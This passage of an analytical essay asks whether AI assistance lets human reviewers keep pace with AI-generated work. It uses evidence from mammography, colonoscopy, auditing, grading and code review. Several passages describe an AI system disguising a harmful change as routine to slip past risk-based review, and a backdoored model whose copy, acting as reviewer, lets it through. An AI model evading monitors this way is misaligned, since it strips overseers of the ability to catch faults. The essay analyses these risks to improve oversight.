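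The catch rate is also hard to interpret. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 ÷ (338 + 82) in the AI group. Radiologists in that group found 76 more cancers than those in the other group, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years. Finding cancers that early is the purpose of screening, but some of these might never have harmed anyone. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of pre-invasive cancer, which is reassuring. However, Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's main analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses. The radiologists also knew which group each scan belonged to and may have tried harder with the new system.

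### Better software or redesigned work

MASAI used Transpara, which was much better software than CAD, and also changed who read which mammograms. Other studies help to separate the effects of these two changes, because they cover programmes that changed only the software or only the way the work was organised.

In Britain, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists working without it, in a trial of 31,057 women. The single reader found 198 of 227 cancers and the pair found 199, but the single reader called back slightly more women, 3.9 percent against 3.4 percent. So even the older software could replace a second reader with little loss. There was not enough evidence to change European practice, though. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) reviewed the research in *Is single reading with computer-aided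 detection (CAD) as good as double reading* and judged it insufficient to say whether one reader with CAD was as accurate as two.

Germany's programme, by contrast, has two radiologists read each scan, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes, and it kept both when it introduced modern AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that among 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand with AI and 5.7 without, and called back slightly fewer women when they used it. In a smaller Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues cite, two radiologists also read each scan, and detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per thousand with AI. Neither study was randomised. The German radiologists chose when to use the AI, and the Spanish researchers compared their patients with women screened earlier.

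| | Usual number of readers | One reader for most or all scans |
|---|---|---|
| Older software | Little or no gain in accuracy (United States) | About as many cancers found with half the readers (Britain) |
| Newer software | More cancers found (Germany, Spain) | More cancers found with 44% fewer readings (Sweden) |

Better software seems to find more cancers whether or not the way of working changes, and the new way of working saves labour with either kind of software. This is unlike the invented factory, where new machines and new practices were useless separately. Most of the extra detection in MASAI therefore probably came from the software, and nearly all of the saved labour came from the rule that one reader was enough for most scans. American clinics could not have saved this labour with CAD, because most of them already had only one reader per scan.

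The way radiologists use the software may still affect detection. In two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, one reader with AI detected only 4 to 5 percent more cancers than two readers. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI did better partly because it used different software and partly because its radiologists saw the risk scores, which can help them look harder at high-risk scans and worry less about faint shadows on low-risk ones. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that her team is now running the AI on the other group's scans, which should show how radiologists with and without AI performed on scans of equal risk.

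MASAI's radiologists may also have improved with practice. Among the first 80,033 women, AI-supported reading found about 20 percent more cancers than reading without AI. Among the last 26,000, it found about 60 percent more, roughly 94 cancers compared with 58, if we subtract the earlier results from the final totals. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the AI and coming to trust it. However, the last group had so few cancers that a change of this size could easily be chance.

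This history suggests that a better assistant can help AI overseers catch more problems as soon as they start using it, but that their employer will get most of the labour savings only after the rules change.

### Accurate predictions that did not help

An accurate assistant does not always improve the catch rate. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, and sometimes the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five specialists.

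The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own about 18 percent closer to them, but on average they became no more accurate and took 4 percent longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, and perfectly combining their judgments with the AI's would have been more accurate than using the AI alone.

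The average hides gains and losses that cancelled out. The AI's estimates helped when they were confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people combine evidence:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before seeing it)

Someone who reasons perfectly has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

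Suppose a shadow on an X-ray makes a radiologist 75 percent sure of disease, or odds of 3 to 1. The AI has analysed the same shadow, and its estimate would triple the odds for someone who had not seen the X-ray. If the AI has detected nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 75 percent. A radiologist who treats the estimate as an independent opinion will triple the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. If the radiologist also gives the estimate half the weight it seems to deserve (b = 0.5), the result is about 84 percent, which is still too high, so telling this radiologist to trust the AI more would increase the error.

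Agarwal and colleagues conclude that either the AI or an unassisted radiologist should usually decide a case. This resembles the routing that Jain and colleagues tested on fact-checkers. But if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, showing them the AI's estimates would be worthwhile in many more cases, so good training could be valuable. Ordinary preparation was not enough, since the participants had studied fifty examples of the AI's output and about 60 percent had used AI in radiology before. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. Sánchez describes a separate trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed bad advice from a model. Neither study can show whether months of feedback on real cases would help more.

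### Longer use in hospitals

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied several years of data from one hospital system, covering 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The hospitals introduced an AI system at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. In the first year of use, radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12 percent, and the rate then stayed about the same.

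This could mean that the radiologists had learned to trust a good system or had stopped checking it. If 200 of every 1,000 flags are false, radiologists who reject 300 are dismissing at least 100 real clots, and those who reject 120 are accepting at least 80 false flags. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how many flags were false, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues do not yet have an estimate of the AI's effect on diagnostic skill. Patients' death rates did not change noticeably, but they depend on many things besides the reading of one scan.

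The efficiency figures are also ambiguous. The average radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4, but the total number of scans rose by only 16 percent. If the two figures cover the same periods, about 40 percent fewer radiologists were reading these scans in a typical month, so much of the increase may come from fewer people sharing the same work. The average time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours. For patients with a clot, it rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours, even though the software moves flagged scans to the front of the queue.

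Radiologists also did not come to agree on when to believe the system, even after five years of using it. Some still rejected about half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them.

In colonoscopy, AI brought a quick benefit, but it may also have a drawback. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, while the software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez reports that in one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 40.4 percent of patients without AI and 54.8 percent with it. This improvement did not require reorganising the clinic.

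A 2025 study of four Polish centres examined how doctors who had grown used to AI performed without it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors may have lost some skill or attention in that short time. But the study was not randomised, and they may also have been more hurried, because the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25 percent of patients in the second period, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first. AI is unlikely to have made them worse while they were using it, so the patients or the working conditions had probably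 changed too. An employer who relies on people to catch what the assistant misses should still test them without it from time to time.

### Audit firms

Auditors examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether they contain serious errors. They have used software to search ledgers since the late 1960s. One measure of their performance is how often companies later have to issue restatements, which correct accounts an auditor had approved.

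Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, used more than 310,000 résumés to estimate how many AI specialists worked at each of the 36 largest audit firms. A one standard deviation increase in a firm's investment in AI staff over the previous three years was associated with a 5 percent reduction in the likelihood of a restatement and a 0.9 percent fall in fees. The same increase was associated with a fall in the number of accounting employees of 3.6 percent after three years and 7.1 percent after four.

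That timing is similar to the two-to-three-year lag that Brynjolfsson reported for computers in firms. The AI specialists mostly worked in a few central teams that built tools for everyone else, so the firms had to hire the specialists, develop the tools and get auditors to use them before audits could improve. But firms that hired AI specialists may also have been improving in other ways. Restatements are also an incomplete measure, because they include only errors that somebody eventually found.

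The firms seem to know less than the researchers do about how these tools affect audit quality. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, published a review of how the six largest firms approve and monitor automated tools, including those that use AI. It found that firms tracked how often their auditors used the tools but did not formally measure the effect on audit quality. These firms are wealthy, specialize in checking other companies' figures, and were already using the tools. If they do not formally measure whether the tools work, many less well-equipped employers of AI overseers probably won't either.

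### Teachers and harsh marks

Programs that mark essays date from the 1960s. In 1999 the company that ran the GMAT, an entrance exam for business schools, began using one in place of the second human marker. It brought in another person when the program and the first marker disagreed by more than a point. Software also replaced one of two readers in the British breast-screening trial. Most teachers mark alone, though, so it matters more for them whether they notice when an AI's mark is wrong.

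Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which researchers showed more than 1,300 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. The teachers corrected overly generous grades about equally often in both cases. But they were much less likely to correct overly harsh grades if they thought an AI had given them, which widened what the researchers call the grading fairness gap by 22 percent.

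A harsh grade is like a false alarm in oversight, and a generous one is like a missed fault. If the grading result carries over to oversight, reviewers who defer to an AI will reject good work more often than they let bad work through. That would waste time but be less dangerous than the reverse. The lung radiologists, however, initially rejected many of the AI's alarms, so which way reviewers err may depend on the profession or on the consequences of an alarm.

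Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. This counts against the hope that overseers will improve simply because a new generation grows up with AI. The researchers are now developing a course that shows teachers when their judgment is likely to fail, but have not yet reported whether it works. Their experiment changed only the label on the grade, so it does not show whether a real AI assistant would help teachers mark more accurately.

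### How long the gains took

The table leaves out chest X-rays, because that experiment did not follow radiologists over time in their normal work.

| Field | Time to wide use | Time to measured gain | What had changed when the gain came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography with older software | About 10 years from approval in the United States | No consistent gain in accuracy after 10 years | No clear gain |
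| Mammography with newer AI | Still spreading | Within a trial that enrolled women for 20 months | Better software, and one reader for most scans |
| Lung clots | 3 years to reach eight sites | No gain in accuracy shown after 5 years | Radiologists rejected fewer flags, for unclear reasons |
| Colonoscopy | Still spreading | Within the first trials | Marks on the doctor's screen |
| Auditing | In wide use at the largest firms by 2022 | About 3 years after firms hired AI staff | Central teams had built tools |
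| Grading | Over 30 years from the first programs to a major exam | No gain in catching errors shown | Software replaced a second marker, which saved labour |

Where computer help produced a gain, the gain took between a few months and about three years to appear. In the other cases, more years of use did not produce one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that checkers must wait a decade or two for computers to help them. It also suggests that employers who buy a poor assistant can't count on practice to make it useful.

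Trials make the wait look shorter than it is, because they begin only after someone has built the software, connected it to the hospital's systems and agreed on new rules. Proving a benefit also takes longer than producing it. Women in the MASAI trial had AI-supported screening from April 2021, but Gommers and colleagues could not report the interval cancers until January 2026. A health service that waited for that result would have started almost five years after the trial did.

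The comparison with AI oversight has an important limit, because in AI oversight the work being checked often comes from the same kind of system that helps to check it. A model that can recognise a certain kind of fault will often avoid making it, so the faults that remain in its work are likely to be ones that a similar model is bad at spotting. Accountants, by contrast, produce most accounts, and X-ray machines produce mammograms, in which tumours are no more likely to appear in the places where Transpara would miss them.

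Tumours also do not try to escape detection. Auditing is closer to AI oversight in this respect, because people who commit fraud hide it and can learn what the auditors' software looks for. Grading may become the closest comparison of the three, because once students write essays with the same models their teachers use to mark them, schools will also face the problem of shared blind spots.

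## When the work to be checked grows faster than the capacity to check it

The technology that helps people oversee AI also produces the work they have to check. Even if their assistants arrive quickly and work well, overseers may therefore end up examining a smaller share of the output every year. By contrast, radiologists and accounts clerks could use software to do much the same work faster or better, because better mammography software does not increase the number of women who need screening, and spreadsheets did not give clerks more invoices.

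### Cheap work and expensive checks

Catalini and colleagues build a model of the whole economy around this problem. For each task, they compare the cost of having AI do it with the cost of having a person verify the result. The first cost falls as computing power and data accumulate. The second is

cost to verify = wage × time until a fault would show ÷ reviewer's experience

A compiler can reject faulty code within milliseconds, but a bad venture capital investment may take years to fail. Experience shortens checking because experts can often tell how something will turn out without waiting, but experts also earn more. If a reviewer with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns five times the wage, each check costs 25 percent more.

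A firm gives a task to AI if that costs less than a person's wage, and has someone check the result if the check costs less than the firm is willing to spend. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably check. They expect the gap to widen because firms can keep adding computing power, while people gain experience slowly.

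The gap between the share of tasks AI can do cheaply and the share people can affordably check can be misleading. Suppose AI can cheaply do 40 percent of tasks and people can affordably check 50 percent, and whether a task can be automated is unrelated to whether it can be checked. The gap is −10 percentage points, yet half of the automated tasks, or 20 percent of all tasks, go unchecked. If AI then becomes cheap enough to do 80 percent of tasks, the gap rises to +30 points and the unchecked share to 40 percent. Catalini and colleagues recognise that the risk comes from the unchecked share rather than the gap.

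The most questionable part of their formula is the time until a fault would show, because including it makes a check cost as much as if the reviewer worked on it for that whole time. They defend this by treating the time as a period of liability, during which the reviewer may have to answer for a mistake. That fits an investment manager better than a code reviewer, who reads a change, approves it and usually bears little personal risk afterwards. The forecast of a widening gap also assumes that tools for reviewers improve more slowly than the AI systems doing the work, and that firms don't raise their spending on checks enough to keep up, though stricter liability could make them do so. The paper's curves illustrate how the gap could widen but don't estimate how fast it will.

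Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute gives a shorter version of the argument in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). He calls the cost of checking a "verification tax":

net gain = time saved in producing a draft − time spent making sure it is trustworthy

Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a motion, or one hour to get a draft from an AI system and four to check it. The AI saves five hours. But if checking the draft means reconstructing the whole argument, and that takes ten hours, the motion takes an hour longer than it would without the AI. Computers mostly avoided this extra checking, since a spreadsheet could spread a wrong figure but did not invent arithmetic. Frey gives the example of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion with fabricated citations that opposing counsel found before the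 firm did.

Frey's argument needs two assumptions: that someone is accountable for the result, and that checking it takes much of the expertise the AI was supposed to replace. Where outputs are standardised and easy to judge, the tax is small. He cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14 percent. (His main example of a large tax is METR's first developer trial, whose result is now out of date.)

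Frey expects productivity growth to disappoint because firms will have to spend time checking AI output, but Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to skip the checking. A lawyer who skips the four-hour check saves nine hours instead of five, and looks more productive until someone finds a false citation.

### Capacity divided by load

Both arguments depend on how much work reviewers can examine compared with how much there is:

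share examined = capacity ÷ load, up to a maximum of 1

The load is the number of outputs multiplied by the time needed to review each one properly. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) uses the ratio of load to capacity to analyze patent offices, courts and peer review. Suppose a team can review everything today, but the load doubles every year while AI assistance steadily raises the team's capacity, doubling it over five years. At the end of that period, the load is 32 times as large and the team can properly review only one-sixteenth of it.

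| Year | Load | Capacity | Share examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.15 | 57% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.32 | 33% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.52 | 19% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.74 | 11% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.00 | 6% |

If the assistance had doubled the team's capacity immediately, the team would have examined all of the output in year 1, half in year 2, and only 6 percent in year 5. When the load grows this fast, how soon assistance starts to work matters less than how much it eventually helps. To examine everything in year 5, the team would need assistance that multiplied its capacity by 32.

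Naito gives a general formula for the time that extra capacity buys. If the load grows at a yearly rate g, multiplying capacity by k postpones the shortfall by

ln k ÷ ln (1 + g) years

If the work to be checked grows 30 percent a year, doubling the capacity to check it adds 2.6 years before the work exceeds capacity. Even permanently cutting the work by 95 percent adds only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

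Naito's argument is about institutions that anyone can send work to, such as a patent office, and the model is not calibrated to any of them. A company that oversees its own AI agents is different because it decides how many tasks to give them. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the review load grew partly because the chief technology officer had asked for twice as many pull requests. A company could instead give its agents only as much work as it can review, although it would give up some of the output it bought them to produce.

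### What 6 percent can be worth

The value of examining 6 percent of the output depends on which 6 percent reviewers examine. Suppose agents produce 3,200 outputs a week, 64 of them faulty. Reviewers have time to examine 200 outputs, and they catch 80 percent of the faults in those.

| How the team chooses its 200 cases | Faults among them | Faults caught | Share of all faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
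| At random | 4 | 3 | 5% |
| By a risk score that works well | 32 | 26 | 40% |
| By a risk score when most faults look routine | 1 | 1 | 1% |

A good risk score makes the same reviewers eight times as effective. The team can also choose cases by how much damage a fault could do. If only 150 of the 3,200 outputs affect payments, access rights or the monitoring of AI systems, reviewers can examine all 150 and still have time for 50 others.

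The last row is the worrying one for safety, because an AI system aiming to get a harmful change past reviewers would try to make it look routine. The AI's confidence may not help reviewers either. In Xu and colleagues' broad test of confidence-based routing, confidence was no better than chance at identifying wrong answers to questions about deception.

Some random checks are therefore worthwhile. If the team uses 20 of its 200 weekly reviews on a random sample of the outputs with low risk scores, it will examine 1,040 of them in a year. With a good risk score, about 11 of these will be faulty, and reviewers will catch about 9. If the fault rate among low-scoring outputs doubled, they would catch about 18. The team could notice from this increase within a year that the risk score is failing, but probably not within a month.

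### What has happened to code review

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams. In these data, a 98 percent increase in merged pull requests accompanied a 91 percent increase in review time, and changes became 154 percent larger. If reviewers had worked 91 percent longer on each of nearly twice as many changes, their total work would have almost quadrupled (1.98 × 1.91). More likely, changes spent some of the extra time waiting for a reviewer. Faros AI also has a commercial interest in publicising bottlenecks, since it sells tools for finding them.

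Larger changes are plausibly harder to check. In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Garousi (2026) points out that a developer can quickly accept or discard a short suggestion but has to inspect a whole generated test suite much more closely. The evidence for this is thin, as it comes from eight sources, seven of them blog posts and similar writing by practitioners.

Independent studies, mostly of public projects on GitHub, have more mixed results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged pull requests from all five agents it examined faster, on average, than those from people, although four of the five agents drew more comments than people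 did. The agents' changes may have been narrower and so easier to approve.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a trend contrary to the capacity model. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14 percent. However, the developer who requested an agent's pull request was the only person to examine it in 40.1 percent of cases, compared with 21.5 percent for human pull requests. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

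Reviewers can look at every change and still give each one less attention, so these figures do not show that they are keeping up. The same study found that agents' pull requests attracted less discussion per changed line. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when promotions reduced the time examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. In the capacity model, the share examined could stay at 100 percent while the catch rate fell.

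### The cap on preprints

Scientific publishing is a clearer example of work outgrowing the capacity to check it. Researchers post papers on the preprint server arXiv, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators decide whether each one is suitable. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions took about eight years to double and then about two years to double again, so doubling the number of moderators would now cover about two years of growth instead of eight.

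The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it improved its moderation tools and procedures. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how quickly anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. AI tools have made that limit uncertain.

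Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, despite its limit on submissions per person. One month is too short to judge the policy, and submissions might have risen even more without it. Naito counts per-submitter limits among the measures that slow the growth of the load, but they do so only if the number of submitters does not grow quickly.

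Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to moderators' available time, although researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result much faster. The same objection applies to any company that slows its AI agents to avoid overloading its reviewers. Most of the work a limit holds back will be sound, so the limit is worth having only if the faults it keeps out are serious enough to justify the delay.

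### How reviewers lose attention and skill

The capacity model assumes that reviewers stay as careful and skilled as they were at the start. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School doubt that reviewers will stay careful. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they argue that as AI errors become rarer, employers must pay people more to keep checking properly.

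When faults are rarer, an employer may have to pay reviewers more per case to get them to check carefully. Suppose checking a case carefully takes effort that a reviewer values at $1, and catches 80 percent of faults. The employer can't see whether the reviewer was careful, so it pays for each case unless a missed fault later comes to light. If 10 percent of cases are faulty, careful checking lowers the reviewer's risk of losing the payment by 8 percentage points (0.10 × 0.80), so the payment must be at least $12.50 to justify the effort (1 ÷ 0.08). If only 1 percent of cases are faulty, the payment must be at least $125.

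Bastani and Cachon conclude that a company may rationally delay a better AI system, drop the human check, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Real reviewers do not respond only to money, though. Radiologists catch most cancers at screening, even though only about five women in a thousand have one. But radiologists are highly trained and well paid, and few code reviewers spend their whole day looking for one kind of fault.

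Planted faults could keep the cost down. If the employer puts a fault in 10 percent of the cases and stops payment when a reviewer misses one, $12.50 is enough no matter how rare natural faults become. The planted cases take up about a tenth of the team's capacity. Bastani and Cachon also suggest using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. A good risk score depends on the same predictability.

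Skill may be harder to preserve than attention. Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which AI takes over the routine work through which beginners used to become experts. In the simpler version of their model, experience changes each year by

routine work + deliberate practice − d × experience

where d is the share of experience that people lose each year. Experience eventually settles at the sum of work and practice, divided by d. Suppose d is 10 percent and a full year of routine work adds 1 unit, so that experience settles at 10. If AI takes over 80 percent of the routine work and nobody replaces it with practice, experience starts falling towards 2. After five years it is still about 6.9, so the loss is easy to overlook at first. But in their cost formula each check already costs about 46 percent more than before.

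As evidence that the loop is breaking, Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. This suggests that firms are hiring fewer beginners, but it does not show that reviewers have become worse. If the theory is right, that decline will take years to appear.

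The equation also assumes that people learn nothing from checking. That seems too pessimistic, because the raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments became more accurate with practice. But a reviewer who has never written a contract may not notice that an important clause is missing. The colonoscopy study suggested that even experienced doctors might lose skill within months of getting AI help, although other changes at the clinics could explain the result.

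A contributor to the World Economic Forum proposes in an opinion article that employers copy aviation, where pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. An employer could have reviewers do some of the work themselves, though this would leave them less time to review. Catalini and colleagues favour simulated practice but argue that it can bring people only to the frontier of current knowledge, because AI can also learn any task that can be simulated perfectly.

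### Work that people do not need to check

The 6 percent figure is calculated as if a person should examine every output, but much AI output doesn't need this. A program can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and automated tests can check many properties of code. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification", because people can confirm the answer without understanding how the AI found it. Naito likewise excludes fields with mechanical checks from the argument about load.

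Suppose tests can take over 90 percent of the load in the first example. The load left for people in year 5 is then 3.2 instead of 32, and a team with a capacity of 2 can check 63 percent of it. But if the load and the capacity keep growing at the same rates, that share falls to about 12 percent three years later. Tests solve the problem permanently only if the proportion of work they can check keeps rising.

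Tests also cover only what someone thought to specify. Catalini and colleagues give the example of code that passes every functional test but introduces a vulnerability deep in the software it depends on. Even with a formal proof, a person has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted to prove.

Many other outputs need no check because a mistake in them would do little harm. An engineer who asks an agent for 50 versions of a chart adds 50 outputs to the total but almost nothing to the work of checking. More reliable AI also reduces the need for checking, but only if its error rate falls faster than output grows. If output grows 32-fold while the error rate falls to a tenth, there are still 3.2 times as many faults. Counts of pull requests or papers are a poor guide to how fast dangerous faults increase, which is what matters for oversight.

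### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

The strongest reason to doubt the capacity model is that the number of AI reviewers can grow along with the work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 AI-written pull requests that an AI had reviewed at least once. The median wait for the first AI review was under five minutes. But the study's figures imply that only about 9 percent of the AI-written pull requests it identified had received an AI review.

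Catalini and colleagues object that AI checkers share blind spots with the systems they check. If a model writes a plausible falsehood, an AI checker trained on similar data is likely to miss it. Their equations represent this as a penalty, "much greater than 1", on the rate at which AI systems drift from what people intended. The penalty applies whenever AI rather than a person does the checking, and they assume its size.

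Blind spots shared by the AI reviewer and the AI writer are a real danger, but the reviewer can still catch more faults than people who can examine only 6 percent of the output. In the example with 3,200 outputs and 64 faults, human reviewers who chose cases at random caught about 3. Suppose an AI reviewer would catch 70 percent of the faults if it shared no blind spots with the writer, but catches only 30 percent because it does. It still finds about 19. People also share blind spots with AI. In the test by Xu and colleagues, people were right much less often on the questions that the AI got wrong.

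An AI reviewer with shared blind spots makes things worse if it replaces a human check, or if a company releases more because of its approval. Suppose the company drops its human reviewers and triples its output to 9,600 because the AI reviewer seems to be handling the load. There are now 192 faults, of which the AI catches about 58 and misses 134. When people checked a random 6 percent of the smaller output, about 61 faults got through. Catalini and colleagues warn of this "false confidence," which requires a bad decision by the company as well as a weak reviewer.

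Deliberate faults are a harder case. If a model hides a backdoor and another copy of the same model reviews the code, the copy may miss it or choose to let it through. Its good record on ordinary bugs would then be weak evidence that it catches the faults that matter most. A reviewer from a different developer should help, but only about 45,000 of the 248,641 pull requests, or 18 percent, had a reviewer that could be identified as a different product from the writer. Different products can also run on the same underlying model.

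A company can measure how serious the problem is for its own systems by having people examine a random sample of the outputs its AI reviewer approved, then doing the same for a reviewer built on a different model. If the second reviewer misses far fewer faults, shared blind spots are a likely reason. These checks use scarce human reviews on work that looks fine, so a team with a long queue of flagged cases will be tempted to stop doing them.

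## Reasons the delay could be shorter for AI oversight

Premise 4, that nothing about AI shortens the delay enough to matter, is probably the weakest of the four. An AI assistant needs little new equipment, the companies with the most advanced systems to oversee also build the assistants, and AI can do some of the preparation itself. How much each difference helps overseers depends on which part of the delay it removes.

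### Gains within a month

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat for a large American software company. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of them an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT, which suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents took a three-hour online course before using the assistant and got no further training. Only two people taught the course, so members of the same team started in different months, and the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with colleagues still waiting for it.

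The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 percent, from 1.97 to about 2.27. Most of the gain came in the first month. It grew slightly in the second month and then held steady, although the researchers had little data beyond the fifth month. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and Hitt had found that the measured benefit of computers kept growing for five to seven years.

Beginners gained far more than experts. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36 percent more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before. New agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, which took unassisted agents eight to ten months. The best agents' customers became slightly less satisfied. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found a sharper split. With AI, the weakest fifth of agents replied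 about 12 percent faster. The strongest fifth replied about 9 percent slower, and the share of their customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points.

This is discouraging for the oversight of advanced AI, because the people who do it are mostly experts. The American company's assistant had learned from the conversations of its best agents, so it mainly passed their methods on to beginners. A review tool that learned from the best human reviewers would likewise do little to improve their work.

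Support work is also easy to judge. A customer who could not log in usually knows by the end of the chat whether the advice worked. The assistant's developer had trained it on many recorded conversations, labelled with whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. So a set of cases with known outcomes existed before anyone took the three-hour course. For an oversight team, such a set would probably be the slowest thing to build.

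Almost all the gain was in speed. The share of problems solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, which could be chance. A review team with a similar gain would handle more cases per hour but catch the same share of faults. The study is good evidence that a team with labelled cases can speed up within weeks, but weak evidence that it will miss fewer faults.

### The laboratories' own clock

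Surveys of business adoption may measure the delay at the wrong companies. Baslandze and colleagues point out that their survey of finance chiefs describes typical firms rather than the few that develop AI, where much of the oversight of frontier models happens. If the main danger is what AI systems do inside the laboratories, how quickly those few companies adopt AI matters more than how quickly all the other surveyed businesses do.

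The laboratories have published some results. Code output per engineer at Anthropic rose by 200 percent in a year, and Anthropic acknowledges that review became a bottleneck and that reviewers skimmed many changes instead of reading them closely. InfoQ (2026) reports that during several months of internal use, engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings from Anthropic's automated reviewer as incorrect. The reviewer raised an average of 7.5 issues in each change of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in each change of under 50 lines.

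The low share marked incorrect is a good sign, though engineers who ignore a comment may not bother to mark it. The reviewer found more issues per line in small changes. Half an issue in fewer than 50 lines is more than 10 per thousand lines, while 7.5 issues in more than 1,000 lines is fewer than 7.5 per thousand. Large changes may contain fewer faults per line because many of them are mechanical, or the reviewer may miss a larger share of the faults in them. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many faults there were.

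At OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7 percent of the automated reviewer's comments, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss more faults in order to keep false alarms low and retain developers' trust. That probably helped it spread quickly. OpenAI also had to learn from experience. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer with access to all the code in a project did much better than one given only the change, and that real use exposed complications that fixed benchmarks had missed.

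These figures show that the laboratories adopted AI review within months. It is still unclear whether their human reviewers now find more faults, because none of the figures is a catch rate or compares people who have the assistant with people who don't.

The laboratories' review workload is also growing unusually fast. If Anthropic's code output kept tripling every year, and the work of reviewing it grew in proportion, doubling the company's review capacity would postpone a shortfall by less than eight months (ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.63 years).

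### Rewriting a program in eleven days

Firms took years to benefit fully from computers, partly because they had to rebuild their procedures and software. AI has recently made some of that work very cheap.

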